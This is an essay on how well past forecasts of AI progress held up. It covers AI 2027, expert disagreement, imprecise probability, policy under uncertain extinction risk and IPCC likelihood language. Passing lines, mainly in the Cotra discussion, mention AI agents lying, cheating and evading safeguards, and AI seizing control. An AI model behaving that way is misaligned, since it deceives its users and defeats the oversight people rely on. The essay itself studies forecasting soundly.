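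In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thought a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

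It is unclear how to apply this rule over longer periods. If something forecast to take six months takes eighteen, it is a year late and has taken three times as long as forecast. We therefore can't use short forecasts that have already resolved to tell whether delays are limited to a year or grow with the length of the forecast. Redwood Research recounts that in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If company forecasts run up to a year late, such AI should arrive by about the end of 2027. If developments take up to three times as long as companies forecast, it could arrive in 2030 or later.

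Todd found that he had also underestimated the pace of AI progress. He had joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributed his errors partly to his tendency to think of progress in percentage points. When scores are low, this makes a rise from 2% to 4% look smaller than a rise from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings.

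Not all forecasts have underestimated AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for a set of AI research tasks and fairly close on two other benchmarks. The largest error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall.

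Forecasters have also erred in different directions depending on what they were forecasting. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures based on research publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

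Forecasters who want to correct for past errors therefore have to choose which errors to use. Discounting optimistic claims because of the 1960s forecasts would have produced bad forecasts of MATH scores in 2022, and raising every forecast because of MATH would have made forecasts of FrontierMath scores in 2025 too high. The 1960s forecasts are also hard to compare with recent ones, because Good and Minsky were predicting human-level AI and recent contestants were mostly predicting test scores. People could easily underestimate how fast scores will rise and still expect human-level AI too soon.

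### Intervals that were too narrow

A forecaster can give a poor central estimate and still be well calibrated if her distribution is wide enough. Many forecasters gave distributions that were too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on questions about AI. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. People gave such narrow and different ranges that no answer could have been inside more than half of them, so Carlini could see they were overconfident before the question resolved. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who did not.

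Todd's own intervals held up better. Of five forecasts he scored, three were inside his interval and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals on unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. His record is therefore compatible with good calibration, although some of the three have not reached their deadlines.

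He also admits that his early forecasts often fell halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since. The midpoint can be a reasonable average for someone who does not know which trend will continue, but neither trend would lead to it. A distribution that reflected this uncertainty would have put substantial probability on each trend and less in the middle. A forecaster who gives only the average, with a narrow range around it, may exclude both outcomes she thinks most likely.

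Combining experts' forecasts can widen the range of outcomes as well as improve the central estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that variation is measured as variance, the combined distribution is about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as wide as a typical expert's. Someone who consults only one expert, even a careful one, will usually get too narrow a range.

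### A major open problem in mathematics

If a claim by OpenAI holds up, the most striking gap between forecast and outcome is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these problems. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

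Todd writes that nobody has formally validated the Navier–Stokes proof and that validation could take several years. By October, OpenAI had announced solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, some of the other results may be important enough to make the forecast of 2054 look much too late.

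A median of 2054 leaves half of the probability for earlier dates, so it does not by itself show how surprised the researchers should have been. Todd had made a forecast for a period much closer to the event, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the proof is correct, something he considered unlikely has happened. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In November 2025, the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, which is an easier condition.

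A few people came closer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit if the results hold, but so many people were making predictions that someone was likely to be right by luck.

### The pace of *AI 2027* and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an especially fast path to superhuman AI month by month, which makes it unusually easy to check. Todd, citing the authors' own update, reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take about 27 to 34 months. The pace could change, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research.

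The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. But the scenario's fastest curve for 80% time horizons was much too steep. One of the scenario's graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that a widely quoted score of 80% was the average of the scores for a company's revenue and its valuation. The valuation had been growing at 44% of the predicted pace, so if this was a simple average, revenue had been growing at about 116% of the predicted pace. A few months later, the valuation was roughly on trend.

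Valuations depend on what investors expect, and revenue on what customers will pay, so neither directly measures progress towards superhuman AI. Still, the scenario has been more accurate than most forecasts from 2025, even though it described the path its authors considered single most likely rather than their median forecast.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2028 when AI 2027 was published, but by late 2025 he was saying around 2030. His group moved its dates earlier again in 2026, most sharply in November. Metaculus's median has also moved both earlier and later.

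A forecaster can move her predicted date for AGI later without becoming less optimistic. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. Her median arrival date is then always about six and a half years away, because 0.9 to the power of 6.5 is roughly one half. Each year without AGI moves that date a year later, even though she has not changed her mind or made a mistake in her reasoning.

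Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus forecasters' median moved three months later. Eleven months had passed, so their expected wait fell by eight months, and on this measure they became more optimistic. Kokotajlo's expected wait grew in 2025, because his median moved about two years later in much less than a year. Both kinds of revision can be sensible. Critics who count every postponement as a failed prediction would also have to count every date that moves earlier, and would find errors among sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

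### Revenue, output and jobs

AI companies have earned more than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may prove too high. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for about 5.7% of work tasks, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected.

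However, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there has been none. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of one percent of American GDP, so AI companies could beat every revenue forecast without visibly changing national output.

People who expected rapid progress in AI but little immediate change in the economy have done better than those who assumed the two would go together. But the economic prediction was easier, because GDP and employment usually change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change did as well as skilled individuals. Success over eighteen months is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to jobs if AI could do most office work.

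Averages may also hide effects on particular groups. The institute's panel expected people with a year or less of experience to stay close to their current low share of new employees at 15 leading technology companies, and some members thought AI was one of the reasons. Jobs for these people could become harder to find even if national employment stayed steady.

### Limits of the scores

Many forecasters graded their own work. Todd chose which of his March 2025 statements to count, and he describes them as informal. *AI 2027* also published the estimate of its own pace. Self-grading is still better than no grading, especially when people publish the original forecasts and the grading rules. The annual State of AI Report does this, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions for the years since 2018. Its 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities,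 since it would be impressive if most of the predictions were unlikely and poor if most were nearly certain.

The choice of questions also affects which forecasters look accurate. Researchers tend to ask about benchmarks that current systems fail, where scores have more room to rise than to fall. If such a test unexpectedly becomes easy, forecasts can be far too low. Contests about household robots or self-driving cars might have produced more forecasts that were too optimistic.

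Even on a single benchmark, scores can depend on the rules. Shortly after Steinhardt's second deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could run code, compared with the 69.6% he had counted. A commenter asked why the higher score should not count in future, and another replied that the forecasting question had excluded calculators from the start. The reply was reasonable, because the people who set the human standard had worked without calculators. But the higher score would have been more useful to someone who wanted to know what AI could do for a mathematician.

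Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters can build up longer records. These would make it easier to identify people who are good at predicting the next model. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open problem to extend such methods to distant questions. The institute's 2022 tournament illustrates the difficulty, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about threats to humanity by 2100, and so gave no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

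## Whether weak evidence rules out a firm view

A firm view can be reasonable even when the evidence is weak. Nobody has much evidence about whether aliens will land next year, but almost everyone is confident that they won't, and this is reasonable because nothing else we know about the world makes a landing likely. The record of past forecasts cannot justify a firm view about advanced AI, so any such view needs support from what else we know about the world. Writers on AI disagree about whether that support exists, and about what people should do without it.

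### Probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the political premise that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials restrict the release of open AI models because of a probability, they must be able to explain where it came from. They then argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

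One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar. This reference class problem is far worse for extinction caused by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these gives much evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

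A forecaster could instead deduce the probability from a reliable model, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often larger ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. A commenter on the essay added that the risk from AI, unlike the risk from asteroids, depends on what developers and governments do.

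The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave almost zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

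Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions could show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

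This overstates the difficulty. The number is so large because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on the other events add noise. Someone who checked only the 1% forecasts would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, her forecasts are already suspect, because that result had only a 5% chance if she was right. But nobody has 300 independent cases of possible AI catastrophe. A checker would have to assume that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI catastrophe, so the argument about track records depends on the argument about reference classes.

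Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules push estimates up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Her median is 0.1%, but a common scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean, 0.37%. They suggest that the median may be closer to what she believes. But the mean is the right number for making decisions, because it is the overall chance of catastrophe given her uncertainty.

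The most direct objection came from a reader, Aryeh Englander, who pointed out that uncertainty weakens the claims on both sides. The essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If the evidence is too weak to show that the risk is high, it is hard to see how it could be strong enough to support either of those claims. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to persuade a parliament, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. A government could follow the rule and decline to restrict AI without believing that AI is safe.

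Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also doesn't apply to most AI timelines. They think forecasts of milestones can be useful, because forecasters can demonstrate skill at making them, but they complain that the milestones are often too easy to matter. For example, they agreed with Metaculus's 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but noted that the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

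Cotra has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her concern about AI do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours and first impressions even when they are good evidence. Such rules slow decisions down, but they let people with very different starting opinions agree. She thinks loosening them would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to well-designed AI regulation.

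But she also thinks the same rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed" when applied to AI. She points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. If AI becomes dangerous within ten years, an eighty-year process will be too slow to help. She hopes scientists can agree quickly enough this time to support serious technical standards, and notes that they already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards.

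The Arrhenius example makes speculative warnings look more reliable than they are, because people remember the ones that came true. A government in 1896 would have had to distinguish his from many that did not. Still, Cotra and the essay mostly address different questions. Someone can accept that a government needs public evidence before it restricts people and still privately believe that the danger is large. The essay argues for limits on what officials may do with a firm view, but it gives much less reason to think that nobody should hold one.

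### Lasting disagreement among experts

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that informed, intelligent people have long disagreed about when transformative AI will arrive, and that many of them know things no single person can fully assess. Someone who gives a narrow range of dates must therefore think it very unlikely that the others see the matter more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". Ord concludes that we should all have broad distributions, which applies to private forecasts as well as public ones. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, and he gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years.

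He also notes that most experts already have broad distributions. Epoch AI collected the leading estimates in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. That year, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped substantially.

Ord argues that both sides of the debate over AI timelines have been revising their forecasts. He cites an essay by Helen Toner, who observed that "short" timelines used to mean ten to twenty years, while many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI within that time. Between 2023 and when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution had also moved later and Erdil's earlier. These revisions matter because if a disagreement lasts because one side refuses to look at the evidence, the other side has no reason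 to broaden its forecast.

The claim that others are right half the time holds only between equals. A reader may have good reasons to trust one forecaster more than another, but this often makes less difference than she might expect. Take Kokotajlo's probability of about 55%, and Erdil's of about 20%, that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. A reader who trusts them equally should say 37.5%. If she gives Kokotajlo four times as much weight, she should say 48%. No weighting takes her above 55% or below 20%, so if she relies on these two people she can't reach a firm view at all. She would need evidence that both of them lack or have misjudged. (With forecasters at 2% and 98%, of course, the weights would matter a great deal.)

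The experts are clearly not independent. They read each other's work and rely heavily on METR's measurements. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the variance of the error in their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

If the errors of twenty forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.525 times that of a single forecaster, so the twenty together are worth about two independent forecasters. The shift Toner described looks like the result of shared errors, since people at both ends of the range moved in the same direction. This strengthens Ord's conclusion. If the experts could all be wrong together, the truth may lie outside the range of their opinions, and a sensible distribution should be wider than their disagreement alone suggests. The number of people in each camp is also weak evidence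 of which camp is right.

Some people accept a broad distribution but argue that most work should still prepare for early arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two common reasons: fewer people are working on that case, and the risk that AI seizes control is higher if it arrives soon. Both reasons concern where effort does the most good, so they don't conflict with Ord's claim about what to believe. Suppose one project helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. On Ord's numbers, the first project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in its scenario as the second would in its own. For someone who gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years, the first only has to do more good than the second.

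The Forethought note, which describes itself as rough, estimates that work on preventing an AI takeover does the most good if research automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, people who can start at once are best placed to help if automation comes early, and funders if it comes later. Work on making the future better, assuming no takeover, does the most good if automation is more than ten years away. Ord thinks his field neglects slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and his forecast gives only a one in five chance that this is too late, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

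Carlini (2025) reached a conclusion similar to Ord's by considering the technology itself. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, published shortly before he joined Anthropic, he wrote that he would not be surprised if language models could outperform experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He would also not be surprised if they had improved only in ordinary ways after five years. He thought something in between was more likely than either.

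Carlini takes the fast case seriously because nobody has found a law that limits language models. Physics explains why a taller tower or a better balloon will never reach the moon, but the supposed limits on language models have been assumptions, and models have already passed several of them. Carlini had made such assumptions himself, and until about 2021 he regarded language models as toys, even after seeing ones that other researchers thought groundbreaking.

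For the slow case, he points to NASA. Its share of the American federal budget rose about fortyfold in its first seven years, and people walked on the moon four years later. But that share soon halved and never recovered, and nobody returned to the moon for the next fifty years, although someone extending the trend in the 1960s might have expected a moon base. AI progress also depends on rapidly growing budgets, which investors could cut.

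Progress since March 2025 has made an immediate plateau less likely than it was when Carlini wrote, though it does not show that funding will continue. Carlini also acknowledges that his argument shows only that both futures are possible. Someone who gives one of them a 5% chance and someone who gives it 40% could both accept that. The argument is most useful against people who rule one of them out.

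### A range instead of a single probability

A broad distribution can still be very precise. Ord's median implies a chance of exactly 50% that transformative AI arrives by 2038. Some philosophers think this is too definite when the evidence is weak, and that a reasonable person should have a range of probabilities instead. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, explains the appeal of this view before rejecting it. In his example, a stranger takes three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would be no better placed to give one.

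On this view, which philosophers call imprecise probability, the right response might be a range such as 10% to 80%. Formally, a person's belief is the set of all probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out. A range would suit Davidson's work on AGI, where an equally careful person could have published 3% or 15% instead of his 8%. Ranges also distinguish between the two people who gave a coin the same 50% chance of heads, because the one who had never seen the coin could give a wide range instead.

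Elga's objection is that a range gives bad guidance about what to do. He asks us to imagine two bets on some claim H, offered one straight after the other to a person who cares only about money and knows that both bets are coming:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

If *p* is the probability of H, the expected value is 15 − 25*p* dollars for bet A and 25*p* − 10 dollars for bet B.

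| Probability of H | Expected value of bet A | Expected value of bet B | Both bets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them. A person whose range runs from 10% to 80% has no clear reason to accept either. If she is free to refuse each bet, she may refuse both, although accepting both would guarantee her $5.

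A government could make the same mistake. Suppose safeguards against early AI and a long research programme each cost 10. The safeguards bring benefits of 25 only if AI arrives early, and the research brings benefits of 25 only if it arrives late. The government might reject the safeguards because AI may come late, and then reject the research because AI may come early. Doing both would have left it 5 better off in either case.

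Defenders of ranges can add a rule against refusing both bets, but Elga argues that each such rule has a problem. If the person must bet as though her probability were the midpoint, 45%, she has to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the exact probability she wanted to avoid. If refusing bet A narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, she has changed her opinion without learning anything about H. She could also plan to accept bet B whenever she has refused bet A. But when bet B is offered, its possible payoffs are the same as if bet A had never existed, and she cares only about the payoffs.

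Philosophers still disagree about this. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also defends ranges against Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Isaac Levi, an earlier advocate of imprecise probability, accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. The planning rule seems better than Elga allows, since a person who knows that both bets are coming can treat them as one choice, and governments often make plans that cover several decisions.

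Elga's argument would not justify much confidence even if it succeeded. He says that the same evidence may permit several probabilities, so one rational person could say 3% and another 15%. He requires only that each have an exact number to act on. That number can be close to 50% and can change a great deal the next day, so a precise forecast need not be firm.

### Predicting the end but not the date

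Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold one of the firmest views about AI but refuse to give a date. Their book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. Its companion site, If Anyone Builds It, calls the timing a "hard call" and says the book covers only a narrow range of topics where they think the answers are easy.

Weak evidence and a firm view can go together in principle. Another page on the site, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves, because she would have to play as well as it does, but she can easily predict that it will beat her. The page argues that as an AI acting in the world gets smarter, it likewise becomes harder to predict what the AI will do but easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

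We can be confident about Stockfish partly because chess players calculate ratings from a long record of games. A player rated 800 points above her opponent should score about 99%. Nobody has a record of contests between AIs and human institutions from which to calculate a similar rating for a future AI. People could also respond in ways that chess does not allow, such as refusing to build the system or turning it off before it becomes strong enough to resist. And even a strong chess program can lose if it starts with too few pieces. A newly built AI might similarly be cleverer than its developers but control very little.

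We also know Stockfish's goal, because its programmers chose it and the rules define checkmate. The chess example supports the claim that a superhuman AI would get what it was aiming for, but doesn't show that the AI would aim for something terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that separately, on the ground that developers can't precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train.

The firmness of the conclusion therefore depends mostly on how likely the AI is to have hostile or indifferent goals, and chess provides no evidence about that. Suppose someone thinks a superhuman AI with such goals would have a 95% chance of prevailing, but gives only a 50% chance that it would have them. She should put the chance of disaster, if anyone builds it, at 47.5%. To reach 90%, she would need to be almost 95% sure about the goals as well. Yudkowsky and Soares may have good arguments for that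 level of confidence. Their refusal to give a date is easier to defend, and fits well with Ord's broad distribution.

### Amodei's 2030 and LeCun's dead end

Amodei's forecasts, which Ord quotes, vary greatly in strength. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said that such AI would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The evidence of early 2025 was good enough to support "possibly", but the claim about 2030 needed much stronger evidence.

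If "almost certainly" means 95%, Amodei was giving odds of 19 to 1. More than a year later, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, which means about even odds that it arrives by then. The two events are similar but not identical. To move from even odds to Amodei's, someone would need evidence 19 times as likely to appear if such AI was coming by 2030 as if it wasn't. Amodei could see unreleased models, but those are most informative about the next few months and are much weaker evidence about whether money, chips or ideas will run short by 2029.

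Amodei also predicted "profound economic, societal, and security implications". Even someone who was 95% sure of the capability, and thought the effects had an 80% chance of following in time, should be only 76% confident of both. Other forecasters have since moved towards Amodei's date, most sharply in November 2026. He may well turn out to be right, but that would not show he was justified in being nearly certain at the time.

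Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is just as firm in the other direction. According to the French outlet Alliancy, he said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. People often hear this claim about a method as a claim about dates. Someone who strongly agrees with LeCun might give language models only a 5% chance of reaching human level by 2035, but give other approaches an independent 30% chance. Her overall probability of human-level AI by then would still be about 34%.

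Carlini usefully suggests that anyone who believes language models have a fundamental limit should say in advance what a model would have to do to prove them wrong. Otherwise, no result can count against the claim. His examples include learning a new board game from its rules alone and solving problems that need more than a fixed number of reasoning steps. Researchers had already partly achieved the second by letting models write out their reasoning before answering. If LeCun means that predicting text will never be enough by itself, he may be right, but companies already train models in other ways too and connect them to tools. If he means that no system developed from today's language models will get there, he needs to explain why those additions won't remove the limit.

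The same evidence that undermines "almost certainly by 2030" also undermines near certainty about this limit. Carlini still suspected that something fundamental would stop language models from improving exponentially, but admitted he had no idea what it was. A suspicion like his justifies putting substantial probability on a slowdown, but doesn't justify ruling out continued exponential improvement.

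### When a decision needs no firm view

Many decisions do not require anyone to settle these disagreements. Suppose a precaution would completely prevent a loss *L* and costs *C*. If the loss has probability *p* without it, the precaution is worth taking when

*C* < *p* × *L*

or when its cost, as a fraction of the loss, is below the probability. Ord's example is a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. The table shows the expected benefit of several precautions, after subtracting their cost, when an eruption would do 100 units of damage. It also shows what happens if another volcanologist persuades the mayor that the chance is 50%.

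| Cost of the precaution | Net benefit at 20% | Net benefit at 50% | Is it worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 35 | Yes, at either probability |
| 30 | −10 | 20 | Only at 50% |
| 60 | −40 | −10 | No, at either probability |

A precaution that costs less than 20% of the loss is worth taking whether the chance of an eruption is 20% or 50%, and one that costs more than 50% of the loss is worth taking in neither case. The volcanologists' disagreement matters only for costs in between. The same reasoning works for someone who has a range of probabilities instead of one number. It also shows why the mayor can't just pick the forecast she prefers. If she treated a 20% chance of an eruption as no chance, she would reject a precaution worth taking.

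Real precautions can fail or cause harm. If one prevents the loss only half the time, the limits fall to 10% and 25%. If a fully effective one has a 5% chance of causing an equally large loss, the limits fall to 15% and 45%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI would create such a risk. If they are right and the added risk is large enough, even a high estimate of the risk from AI would not justify restrictions. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Such policies pass the test at any probability, provided that they don't make things worse if the risk is high, which was Englander's concern.

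The calculation gives less help with extinction because the range of probabilities is so wide. The middle half of the experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, so those experts would agree about a precaution only if it cost less than 0.25% of the loss or more than 12%. Some people also regard the loss as practically infinite, since extinction would prevent all future lives. The rule would then justify any precaution at any price, however small the probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. If the loss is finite, cheap measures such as requiring companies to report serious incidents could be justified even at the low end of the experts' range. Stopping AI development would cost far more, and justifying or rejecting it on these grounds requires a firmer estimate than the evidence provides.

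## How forecasters mark off opinion, projection and prediction

Someone who says AI will do programmers' work by 2029 may be reporting a hunch, deferring to people she trusts, extending a trend, describing one possible future, or making a prediction that others can score. Her listeners need to know which of these she is doing, because different evidence would count against each.

### Five kinds of statement

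A personal impression is what someone concludes from her own reading of the evidence, before she considers what others think. An all-things-considered belief is what she concludes after giving weight to their views. In a conditional projection, a forecaster describes what follows if named assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. A scenario is one detailed path the future might take. In a forecast with a resolution rule, the forecaster gives a probability that an event will happen by a deadline and specifies in advance how to decide whether it did.

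| Kind of statement | "AI will do programmers' work by 2029" in this form | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personal impression | "From using coding agents, I'd say 60%." | Bad reasoning, or evidence she overlooked |
| All-things-considered belief | "A colleague I trust as much as myself says 20%, so I say 40%." | A series of such beliefs that turns out badly calibrated |
| Conditional projection | "If METR's 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will pass a working year in December 2028, and AI will then be able to do the work." | The horizon passes a working year on time, but AI still can't do the work |
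| Scenario | "In 2028 a large software company lets agents maintain all its code. In 2029 it dismisses its programmers and its rivals follow." | A step that could not happen, or that contradicts another step |
| Forecast with a resolution rule | "I give a 30% chance that one of today's ten largest software companies will report, by the end of 2029, that it has halved its programming staff since 2026." | A poor score over many such forecasts |

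The last version is the easiest to check, but its claim is slightly different from the original. A company might keep programmers whom AI could replace, or lay off programmers because its sales fell. The speaker can therefore give the last version 30% and the original claim 40% without contradiction. Resolution rules often make a forecast easier to check by replacing the original event with one that matters less.

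Mixing up personal impressions with views already adjusted for other people's opinions leads people to count the same opinion twice. Suppose two equally well-informed people have personal impressions of 60% and 20%. The second then moves halfway towards the first and reports 40%. A reader who averages the two reports gets 50%, because the first person's view counts once directly and again through the second person's report. If both had reported their impressions, the reader's average would have been 40%.

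### Projections and predictions in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, needs these distinctions because future warming depends on how much people emit. Scientists can use a climate model to calculate warming under given emissions and publish the result without guessing what governments will do. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone calls it "most likely". The glossary defines a scenario as a coherent, plausible description of a possible future, but not a forecast. A World Bank glossary makes the same distinction and stresses that a projection's assumptions about the economy and technology may not come true.

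Someone can therefore trust the physics in a projection while doubting the assumed emissions. But people sometimes repeat a projection as if it were a prediction. Many studies and news reports described the results of one very high emissions scenario as "business as usual", meaning the future to expect if governments did nothing new. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020, because emissions that high had become increasingly implausible.

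The IPCC also separates the strength of the evidence from the probability of the outcome. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors a scale for each. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities.

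| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". An author who calls it only "likely" is correct but gives the reader less information than "very likely" would.

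Separate scales for likelihood and confidence let an author say with very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. An assessor might also call AGI by 2050 "about as likely as not", on limited evidence and with low agreement. Only the coin's probability is resilient. But under the IPCC's usual convention, a likelihood term implies high or very high confidence unless the authors indicate otherwise, so an assessor who followed it strictly might decline to give AGI a likelihood at all.

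Even people who write IPCC reports find it hard to separate the confidence and likelihood scales. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*. The respondents gave wider probability intervals for a likelihood term when it was paired with medium rather than high confidence, and their intervals only partly matched the official bands. Their confidence also depended more on the evidence than on agreement among scientists. A reader who widens the interval when confidence is lower may be adding uncertainty that the IPCC authors had already included, although it is reasonable to be less sure of a probability that rests on weaker evidence.

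### Numbers for words

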